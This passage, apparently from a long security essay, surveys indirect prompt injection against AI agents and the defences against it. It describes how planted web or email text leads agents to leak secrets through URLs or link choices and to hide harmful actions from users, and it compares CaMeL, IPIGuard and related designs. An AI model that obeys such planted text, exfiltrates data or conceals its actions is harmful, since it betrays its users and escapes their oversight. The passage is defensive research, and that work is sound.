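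Defences within the search helped little. Rewording the user's question lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings could recover the loss. A filter for unnatural text worked only until the researchers adapted the planted text to pass it.

### Restricting what the assistant may search

A closed-world design would have kept the EchoLeak email out, as long as the employee didn't select it. But Copilot's main attraction is that it can find things its user hasn't selected. The possible restrictions compare like this:

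| What the assistant may read | Can an outsider's email enter? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can open | Yes | Nothing |
| Only documents the user names | Only if the user names it | Anything the user has forgotten or never knew about |
| Only items by internal authors | Only if a colleague forwards or copies it | Messages from customers, suppliers and job applicants |
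| Internal or external items, but never both | Yes, but not alongside internal files | Answers that combine the two |

Copilot users can already get close to the second arrangement in the table. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, they can switch off access to their work data and attach the files they want. Copilot may still use the public web unless an administrator has disabled that. Microsoft also suggests adding "Use this file only" to a prompt, but an instruction to the model protects less than a switch that keeps the other data out.

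Naming documents works well for tasks such as summarising a contract or comparing two reports, but badly for a question like "Has anyone promised this customer a discount?", where the employee doesn't know where the promise might be. If they attach the wrong emails, the assistant may confidently answer no.

Restricting the search by author, as GitHub's integrity filter does, would keep it more useful. When Aim disclosed EchoLeak, Ravia wrote that no administrator setting could have stopped it. In July 2026 Office 365 for IT Pros described a new preview setting that could have prevented it. The setting blocks Copilot from using or summarising email from any domain not on the organisation's own list. It is off by default, and Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* gives February 2027 as the planned date for general release.

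With this setting on, Copilot's inputs still aren't closed, because a similarity search chooses them, but strangers can no longer add emails to the collection it searches. The rule checks only the sender, so hostile text could presumably still get in if a colleague forwarded it or an intruder used a colleague's account. It also doesn't cover attacks that bypass retrieval. In August 2026 Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw that let a hostile prompt in through a specially made link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

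How much the setting limits Copilot's usefulness depends on the user's job. Microsoft illustrates Copilot's search with a request to find an email in which a colleague praised a supplier's design work. The restricted search could still find that email, but not the supplier's reply with a price. An engineer who writes mostly to colleagues might hardly notice the restriction, but Copilot would miss most of the correspondence that matters to someone in sales or recruitment. When Copilot can't find relevant sources, it may give a more general answer, so the user may not realise that the setting has excluded the best evidence.

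As a compromise, Reddy and Gujral suggest that the assistant use internal sources by default, include outside ones only when the user asks, and keep the two in separate answers. An employee could then ask what a customer wants and, separately, what the company's price list allows, but would have to compare the answers without the assistant's help. Separating them protects internal files from a hostile email but doesn't protect other messages from outside, because a search of external mail could still put the hostile email in the same prompt as a lawyer's advice or another customer's contract.

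## Opening links during a run: web pages and URL previews

A mailbox contains only what people have sent to it, but an agent that opens links can read anything on the web. The page it opens may contain hostile instructions, and the address it requests, or URL, can carry private data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an attacker can collect the data from the log. EchoLeak used the employee's browser to make the request, but an agent with a web tool can make it directly.

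### A preview that starts a leak

Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link a user mentions, such as the page's title and a short description. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested what happens when the previewed page contains hostile instructions. ("Egress" is a network term for traffic that leaves a system.) Each run of the experiment went like this:

1. The user asked the agent to summarise a page and gave its address.
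2. Ordinary code fetched the page and added its text to the context, which also contained secret data.
3. Instructions in the page told the model to send the secret to another server.
4. If the model complied, it made a web request that contained the secret, and then answered the user.

The second step is a form of prefetch, because code follows a link from the user's message before the model does anything. The leak also requires a tool for making web requests, which the agent no longer needs once code has fetched the page.

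The researchers used one small open model, qwen2.5:7b. They put the instructions in the page's title, description, main text or link text, and had the agent reach the page directly or through a redirect. The instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, and data left the system in 423 of the 480 runs (88 per cent). In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

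Requests for the whole secret worked in 238 of 240 runs, and requests for pieces worked in 185 of 240. The 185 includes runs in which only some pieces arrived. Splitting the secret makes each request look less suspicious, but gives the model more steps to get wrong.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Tell the model never to follow instructions from web content | 20 |
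| Put tags around web content that mark it as untrusted | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 |
| Allow requests only to approved domains | 0 |
| Block suspicious addresses | 0 |
| Block addresses that contain words such as "password" | 0 |
| Block addresses that contain random-looking text | 0 |
| All of these | 0 |

The result for approved domains is the easiest to interpret, because the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs and code stopped it every time. The last two address filters are harder to judge. With the filter for random-looking text, the model attempted no requests. The researchers suggest that it avoids such text when a monitor is active, but the filter they describe checks addresses after the model writes them, so it shouldn't affect what the model writes. The filter for suspicious addresses had an advantage because it blocked a word that appears in the paper's sample attack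 address.

The setup favoured the attacker in other ways too. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt contained almost nothing except instructions for calling tools, and the model was far less capable than current ones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Tests on a wider range of models give that argument little support.

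### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Across 41 scenarios, participants wrote hostile text for something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a file. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user. In one scenario, the attack required the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

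Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The *attack success rate*, here the share of attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also varied by setting:

| Setting | What the agent does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Calls tools for email, shopping, finance and similar tasks | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
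| Coding | Runs commands and edits code | 2.51% |

Individual models didn't always follow this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest at computer use, where 16.2 per cent of attacks worked.

More capable models were not more vulnerable overall. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weakly negative and not statistically significant. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the most capable was also the most resistant. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

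Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what happens in practice, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, so an expert might do considerably better. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked in 44 to 81 per cent of reruns on each of the other models.

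### Rates for newer models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, includes a web browsing test with 110 simulated environments. Each was built so that the agent always encountered a hostile page or screen, and the attacker had ten attempts in each.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with a success, no safeguards | Environments with a success, with safeguards |
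|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0 |

The safeguards are a detector that checks tool results for planted instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A result of 0 out of 110 is encouraging, but the true share of such environments could still be as high as 3.4 per cent by the Wilson formula used for GitInject's five runs. The attacks also came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer models or their safeguards.

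An adaptive attacker did much better in coding tasks. The security company Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 57 per cent of the time without the detector and 13 per cent with it. Even with the detector, the program succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Without the detector, all the successful attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a separate classifier suspects the request involves hacking, which happened in about 64 per cent of cases. This safeguard made the system easier to hijack, since none of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

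Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But it also reports that the model follows some malicious instructions more readily than its predecessors did.

### When the attacker can try again

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection if an attacker can try many times. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

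1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At 0.5 per cent, the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker would need 139 attempts for a better than even chance.

The independence assumption is only roughly true. Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, and these allow a comparison:

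| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Among models from other companies, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result after 15 attempts, at 9.2 per cent, and most were at between 24 and 53 per cent.

A formula that assumes independent attempts can greatly overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported that, in one setting, a single attempt against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent.

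The formula gives too high a figure because an average rate mixes easy and hard scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on average across 100 scenarios. If the chance is 1 per cent in every scenario, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 63 scenarios. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average is the same, but the attacker will succeed in only one scenario, however many attempts they make.

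An attacker who learns from failures can have the opposite effect, because later attempts are better than the first. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a particular agent.

Attackers can also send the same text to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If an average of 0.5 per cent of the agents that read it comply, the expected number of victims is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because expected values still add.

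### Hostile instructions on the live web

All these experiments made sure that the agent saw the hostile text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how often such text appears on real websites. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 copy of the web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then filtered out matches such as news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

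Thousands of these instructions were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot, and about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Most were not meant to steal data. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. In the main search, site operators had placed 81 per cent of the instances themselves, 18 per cent were in material such as job advertisements, and 2 per cent were in users' comments. About 70 per cent of all instances were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

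The researchers also ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised pages containing these instructions. Compliance reached 8 per cent for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but was 0.2 to 1.1 per cent when the format preserved the page's structure. Converting pages to plain text saves space, but it may remove clues that a sentence came from a hidden comment and not the article.

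Eight pages in a million is probably an underestimate. A keyword search can't find attacks written as ordinary requests, like the one in GitLost, and a website can hide hostile text from everyone except visitors that identify themselves as AI agents. The average is also a poor guide to the risk to a particular agent, because an attacker can send that agent a link or write a page that ranks highly for searches it is likely to make.

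### The effect of retrieval itself

None of these experiments shows whether a model is more likely to obey hostile text because it retrieved that text during the run. *Silent Egress* varied the text's position within the page, but always delivered the page through a preview. The competition put its attacks in material the agent was processing, but didn't test the same text in the user's initial message. GitInject's paired tests compared a configuration file with a pull request's description, two sources that differ in authority.

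To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would give a model the same task twice, with the same hostile text in the initial prompt one time and in a tool result the other. Either placement could make the model more likely to obey the text. A model trained to distrust tool results, for example, might obey it more often in the initial prompt. Anthropic's detector checks tool results, so a workflow that pastes a web page into the prompt may also bypass that protection.

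Such a test would still not measure how many more strangers can reach an agent that browses freely.

### Rules for opening links

AI companies have different rules to stop agents from leaking data through URLs. OpenAI lets ChatGPT open a URL automatically only if that exact URL is already in an index of public web pages, which a crawler builds without access to users' conversations. A URL that contains someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index. If the URL isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request after seeing a warning. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, as the approved Microsoft service did in EchoLeak.

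OpenAI says the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. Its index can contain hostile pages, and an agent may open one automatically.

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model can open only URLs already in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, results from the developer's own tools, or earlier search results and fetched pages. This prevents the model from constructing a URL itself, the simplest way to send data out. Anthropic still warns of "residual risk" and advises developers concerned about leaks to limit the tool to known domains, limit the number of requests or turn the tool off.

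When Anthropic launched the tool in September 2025, Willison (2025) hoped for a stricter rule that allowed only URLs from the user's own prompts. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack by Ayush Paul that exploited links in fetched pages, which Claude's chat product then allowed the model to follow. Paul used a website to present the model with a series of links and persuade it to choose among them based on the information it had about the user. Although the model never wrote a URL itself, its choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

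Each time an agent chooses one of m links, it can leak up to log₂ m bits of data. Ten choices among 32 links can therefore leak up to 50 bits, more than twice as much as one reply from the issue labeller.

Anthropic responded by preventing Claude's chat product from following links inside fetched pages. Its tool for developers still allows these links by default, though developers can now exclude them, according to *網頁擷取工具*, a later Chinese edition of the tool's documentation. The tool also rejects URLs that seem to contain a password or access key, unless that credential is in the system prompt or the user's message.

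| Rule | Protection against hostile text coming in | Protection against data going out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved domains | Partial | Strong, if code also checks redirects | Hostile posts on approved sites |
| Only URLs in a public index | Little | Blocks addresses built from private data | Hostile public pages, and in principle signals through the choice of page |
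| Only URLs already in the conversation | Little | Blocks addresses the model constructs | Hostile search results, and signals through links in fetched pages |
| The same, without links from fetched pages | Slightly more | Also blocks a series of links like Paul's | Hostile pages that the user or a search supplies |

These rules work less well for agents triggered by events. In the hypothetical issue 412, a stranger's bug report links to a crash log on another site. If that address isn't in the public index, OpenAI's rule may require a person to approve opening it, but an agent running at three in the morning may have nobody to ask.

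Anthropic's rule has the opposite problem. If the workflow pastes the issue into the user's message, the model may open the stranger's link because it counts as one the user supplied. The model can't open a link that appears only in the developer's system prompt, even though the developer is far more trustworthy than the stranger. A workflow's author can correct this by excluding user messages as a source of links and having code fetch the crash log before the run if the log's host is on an approved list.

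## AgentDojo: fixing the plan before reading the data

Rules about links limit which pages an agent can open. Another approach lets the agent read what it needs during the run but fixes beforehand what it will do with the text. An email can then supply a date or an address but can't add a new action. This suits a request such as "send my schedule to my boss" much better than "do what this email asks", where the action depends on the email.

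Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced the benchmark that researchers most often use to test such designs. It simulates four sets of applications:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Chat (messages and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
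| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while planted text tells it to send money to the attacker. Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge, because text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

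AgentDojo also tested a simple defence in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any data, and code disables the rest. With this defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in only 7.5 per cent of cases, largely because many users only wanted something read, while the attacker needed to send or change something. But in 17 per cent of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The method also fails when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has seen a result.

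### Plan-then-execute

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a stricter version called *plan-then-execute*. The model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and it can't depart from that list later. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a boss named John Doe, the plan contains two calls:

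1. Read today's calendar.
2. Email John Doe, with the body left blank for now.

Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. The boss might receive a false schedule or a link to a malicious site, sent from an employee's real account.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, replaces the list of calls with a computer program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it, describes the main parts, which work together like this:

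1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. It never sees the data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables.
3. When the program needs to understand a text, the interpreter passes that text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date.
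4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, code checks those records against a security policy.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through an example in which the agent takes an address from an email and sends a message to it. A simplified program might be:

```
email = read_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find the sender's address", email)
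send_email(to=address, subject="Received", body="Thank you.")
```

The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from the email, while the subject and body stay trusted because the privileged model wrote them. Text planted in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so the thank-you note might go to a stranger, but the planted text can't change the note's wording or add a second message. If the body contained private data, the policy would have to stop the message from going to that address.

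These records resemble the secrecy and integrity labels in GitHub Agentic Workflows, but they are attached to individual values rather than to the whole agent. With CaMeL and a suitable policy, the agent in GitLost could have posted a comment based on the public README, but the interpreter would have blocked one that contained the private file.

A program can also contain conditions, and it can open a file named in an email. Its dependencies can therefore be dynamic, like those of the INDIRECT formula, so an agent that uses CaMeL isn't generally closed. The program restricts what the agent does more than what it reads. An attacker can still influence which of the prepared branches the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*.

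### What CaMeL costs

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 63.5 per cent of tasks without CaMeL but only 30.0 per cent with it. Attacks succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time without CaMeL and never with it. This is a harsh test of the design's usefulness, because a weak model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own.

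CaMeL lowers task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

One reason for the loss is that the privileged model needs the format of a tool's results in advance. An ordinary agent can read a result and find that the date is in the third column. For CaMeL, the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output. A company can do this for its own tools with modest effort, since it only has to describe each one once, but a stranger's web page follows no such description.

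They also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases per model, with a larger set of attacker goals. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the defence gave it no measurable benefit on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large study.

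### When data becomes an instruction

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited the same mistake. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The coordinating agent gets the details from a database agent, including an entry that contains planted text, and puts the summary into a written request to a messaging agent. Each agent uses CaMeL, but the messaging agent's privileged model receives the planted text as part of its user's request and writes a program that also emails the details to an outsider.

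To fix this, the researchers passed data between agents separately from instructions. After that, no attack succeeded, but the change lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

A workflow's author can make the same mistake with a single agent by pasting a new issue into the request, as the Codex labeller does. The planner then reads a stranger's text before writing the plan, and plan-then-execute doesn't protect against hostile text in the request. A safer workflow would show the planner only the author's fixed instructions and treat the event payload as data. But the planner would then have the same information for every event, so it wouldn't need to write a new program each time. The author could have the planner write one program, then check and reuse it, which would come close to GitHub's scripted workflows.

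### Tasks whose next action is in the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an exact test for whether a fixed sequence of actions can be enough. Let D be the set of possible contents of the user's email, files and accounts. For each d in D, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is *data-independent* if

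⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. In their examples, an action can refer to an earlier result by name. "Send my last three emails to Ana" therefore passes the test, because the agent can forward the emails without knowing what is in them.

An agent can't fix a single sequence of actions in advance for a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, because one person's list may contain a bill to pay and another's a room to book. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan without ever seeing the list. It can include branches for entries it expects, such as bills, but it can't add a branch after the quarantined model has read an unexpected entry.

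How much this matters depends on the tasks and on how rigid the plan is. *ActGuard* (2026) compares agents that plan everything at the start with agents that choose one step at a time. Across three models and without attacks, the first group completed 10 to 16 per cent of tasks and the second completed 59 to 72 per cent. Under attack, the first group completed none. Stopping hostile actions by fixing the whole plan in advance therefore also prevents nearly all useful work.

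### IPIGuard: unplanned reads, but no unplanned actions

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the plan as a graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means the second call depends on the first one's result. The model builds the graph before reading any outside text and marks details that aren't available yet as unknown. During the run, it fills them in from the results of earlier calls.

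In one example, a user asks about a hotel in Tokyo and wants a calendar reminder if the rating is above 4 and the price is under 200. The graph contains calls to look up the rating, price and address, and a call to create the reminder, whose location is still unknown. A hotel review contains a hostile instruction to reserve a different hotel. The agent can't do so because the graph has no call for making reservations.

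An and colleagues call a request a *dynamic planning task* when later tool calls depend on earlier responses. If the agent needs more information, IPIGuard lets it add calls to tools that only read data, but not calls that send a message or make a payment. In one example, the agent has to find the chat channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug. The original graph includes a call to read one channel, but the agent finds that there are four, so it adds calls to read the other three.

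With no attacks, IPIGuard running on GPT-4o-mini completed 67.0 per cent of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, one task fewer than the undefended agent, which completed 68.0 per cent. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 13.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a separate comparison, turning off the extra reads reduced completed tasks from 67 to 50. Evidently, many of the benchmark's tasks need reads that the model can't plan in advance, although it can plan all the actions they need.

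The extra reads can do more harm than An and colleagues suggest. They found that slightly more attacks succeeded with these reads, and attribute this to cases such as visiting a website the attacker named, which they consider to have no real impact. But a web request can carry private data in its address, as the experiments with URL previews showed. An extra read can also bring a private file into the context just before the agent writes an email that was already in the plan. IPIGuard would therefore still need a small read scope and rules for opening links.

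Another problem arises when the user's task and the attack need the same tool. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Spotify the difference after a price rise, and planted text in the transaction history asks for a transfer to someone else. The plan already includes a payment. IPIGuard lets the model make a pretend payment in response to the planted request, tells it that the payment succeeded, and then has it fill in the details of the real one. This relies on the model's behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that it occasionally fails.

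### Letting some decisions wait

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, an agent that can learn a little from untrusted text before it chooses an action. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the event. FIDES hides the emails from the planning model and has a quarantined model answer yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the time and names, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without reading them.

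A yes-or-no answer contains one bit, so planted text can do little more than cause or prevent the calendar entry, or change its details. FIDES can also let the quarantined model choose from a list of actions. A choice from eight actions contains three bits, which is still too few to carry a new instruction. But somebody has to write the list before the agent reads the email.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with a system called Prudentia. Prudentia gives its planning model the security rules, so the model can look for a way to complete the task without breaking them. It can also prompt a person to *endorse* a piece of text, after which the agent treats that text as trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

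The table compares three agents on AgentDojo, all using GPT-5. The last column gives the total number of approvals and endorsements for all the tasks an agent completed, averaged over five runs of the benchmark.

| Agent | Completed with no human step | Completed with unlimited human steps | Total human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
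| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

For an agent that starts at three in the morning, the first column of results matters most. The researchers counted these steps without real people, assuming that people would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because someone who misses one hostile line among ten ordinary ones approves all eleven. Endorsement does avoid the problem of comments that change after a maintainer has read them, because it applies to a stored copy.

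AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, doesn't need a person. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies the format of the answer it will accept, such as a list of names and email addresses. A separate worker agent reads the result and returns only those fields. The worker can call more tools, but another model first checks any call that could change something. That model is given the user's request and the list of calls, but not the results.

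The following figures all come from AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and the same type of attack:

| Design | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Attack success, without and with the defence | Text processed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as run by Wen and colleagues | 63.5% → 30.0% | 30.7% → 0.0% | About 7 times |
| IPIGuard | 68.0% → 67.0% | 27.2% → 0.6% | About 2.4 times |
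| AgentSys | 63.5% → 64.4% | 30.7% → 0.8% | About 4 times |

AgentSys and IPIGuard keep nearly all the agent's usefulness but leave a small risk. When an attacking program kept rewriting the hostile text, the success rate against AgentSys rose to 2.1 per cent overall and 6.9 per cent in banking. Planted text sometimes gets through because a field meant for a name can still hold a sentence. The main agent must also specify what kind of answer it needs before the worker reads anything. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for exploratory work, where an investigator often doesn't know what will matter.

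### "Do what the email asks"

Suppose a company's agent starts whenever a customer's email arrives and is instructed to do what the customer asks. One customer writes, "Please resend the March invoice, move Thursday's call to Friday, and change our delivery address to the one in the shared document."

A closed-world agent gets the email and, through a fixed query, that customer's invoices. It can resend the invoice if the workflow's author included that action. It can't read the shared document, so it has to leave the address unchanged or ask the customer to paste it into a reply.

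Under a fixed plan, the planner sees only the instruction, so it can't tell what should happen after the agent opens the email. If the planner writes branches for invoices and calls, the agent can complete the first two requests. IPIGuard would also let the agent open the shared document, but the agent could change the delivery address only if the plan already contained that action. An agent with free retrieval can complete all three requests.

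| Arrangement | Requests it can complete | What a hostile email could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world agent that can resend invoices | Invoice | An unwanted copy of an invoice |
| Fixed plan with branches for invoices and calls | Invoice, call | Either of those actions, with misleading details |
| Choice from a list that includes address changes | All three | Any action on the list |
| Free retrieval and choice of actions | All three | Anything the agent's tools and credentials allow |

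The last request is useful to an honest customer and to a thief who wants the next delivery. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's instructions from planted ones would have trouble here, because its user told it to obey the email. An and colleagues therefore argue that people should avoid such requests. This advice is good for someone typing a request, but less helpful to a company that built its agent to handle incoming mail. The company could instead narrow the instruction, for example to "if a customer asks for an invoice, send it to the address on file", and have a person approve address changes.

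*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, gives some evidence that more specific requests are safer. In the banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the action open, and 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. The groups were small, but the same pattern generally appeared in the other settings.

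### Are the benchmark's tasks too simple?

AgentDojo's tasks each need at most 18 tool calls and contain at most about 7,000 tokens of data. An agent that fixes a bug or traces a failure may need far more calls and data. Debenedetti and colleagues asked for stronger attacks and for harder tasks that an agent couldn't solve by choosing its tools in advance. The benchmark also doesn't cover most of the attacks that worked on GitHub in the GitInject tests.

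Fixed plans probably look better on simple tasks than they would in open-ended work. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of repairing software, where each change affects what the next error will be, so nobody can write the full plan at the start. The paper argues that agents must be able to revise their plans, and that their security rules must change accordingly. But an attacker's planted text might then influence the revision, for example so that the new rules permit a larger payment.

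AssetOpsBench is closer to professional work, and CaMeL still lowered the strongest models' scores on it by 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out 29 of its 141 tasks because nobody could complete them as written, for example when the database had no data for the requested dates. This was reasonable, since those tasks mostly test how a model reports failure. But people at work often ask for things that are impossible as stated, and an agent with a fixed program has little ability to look for an alternative.

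The objection is weaker for routine jobs. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark where an agent comments or votes on posts in simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab. Every task was data-independent, and Prudentia stopped all the attacks without asking a person for anything. With every model they tried, it also completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent. Labelling issues and writing release notes are much more like these tasks than like repairing software. A company could check its own case by counting how many of a few hundred past events one fixed program would have handled correctly.
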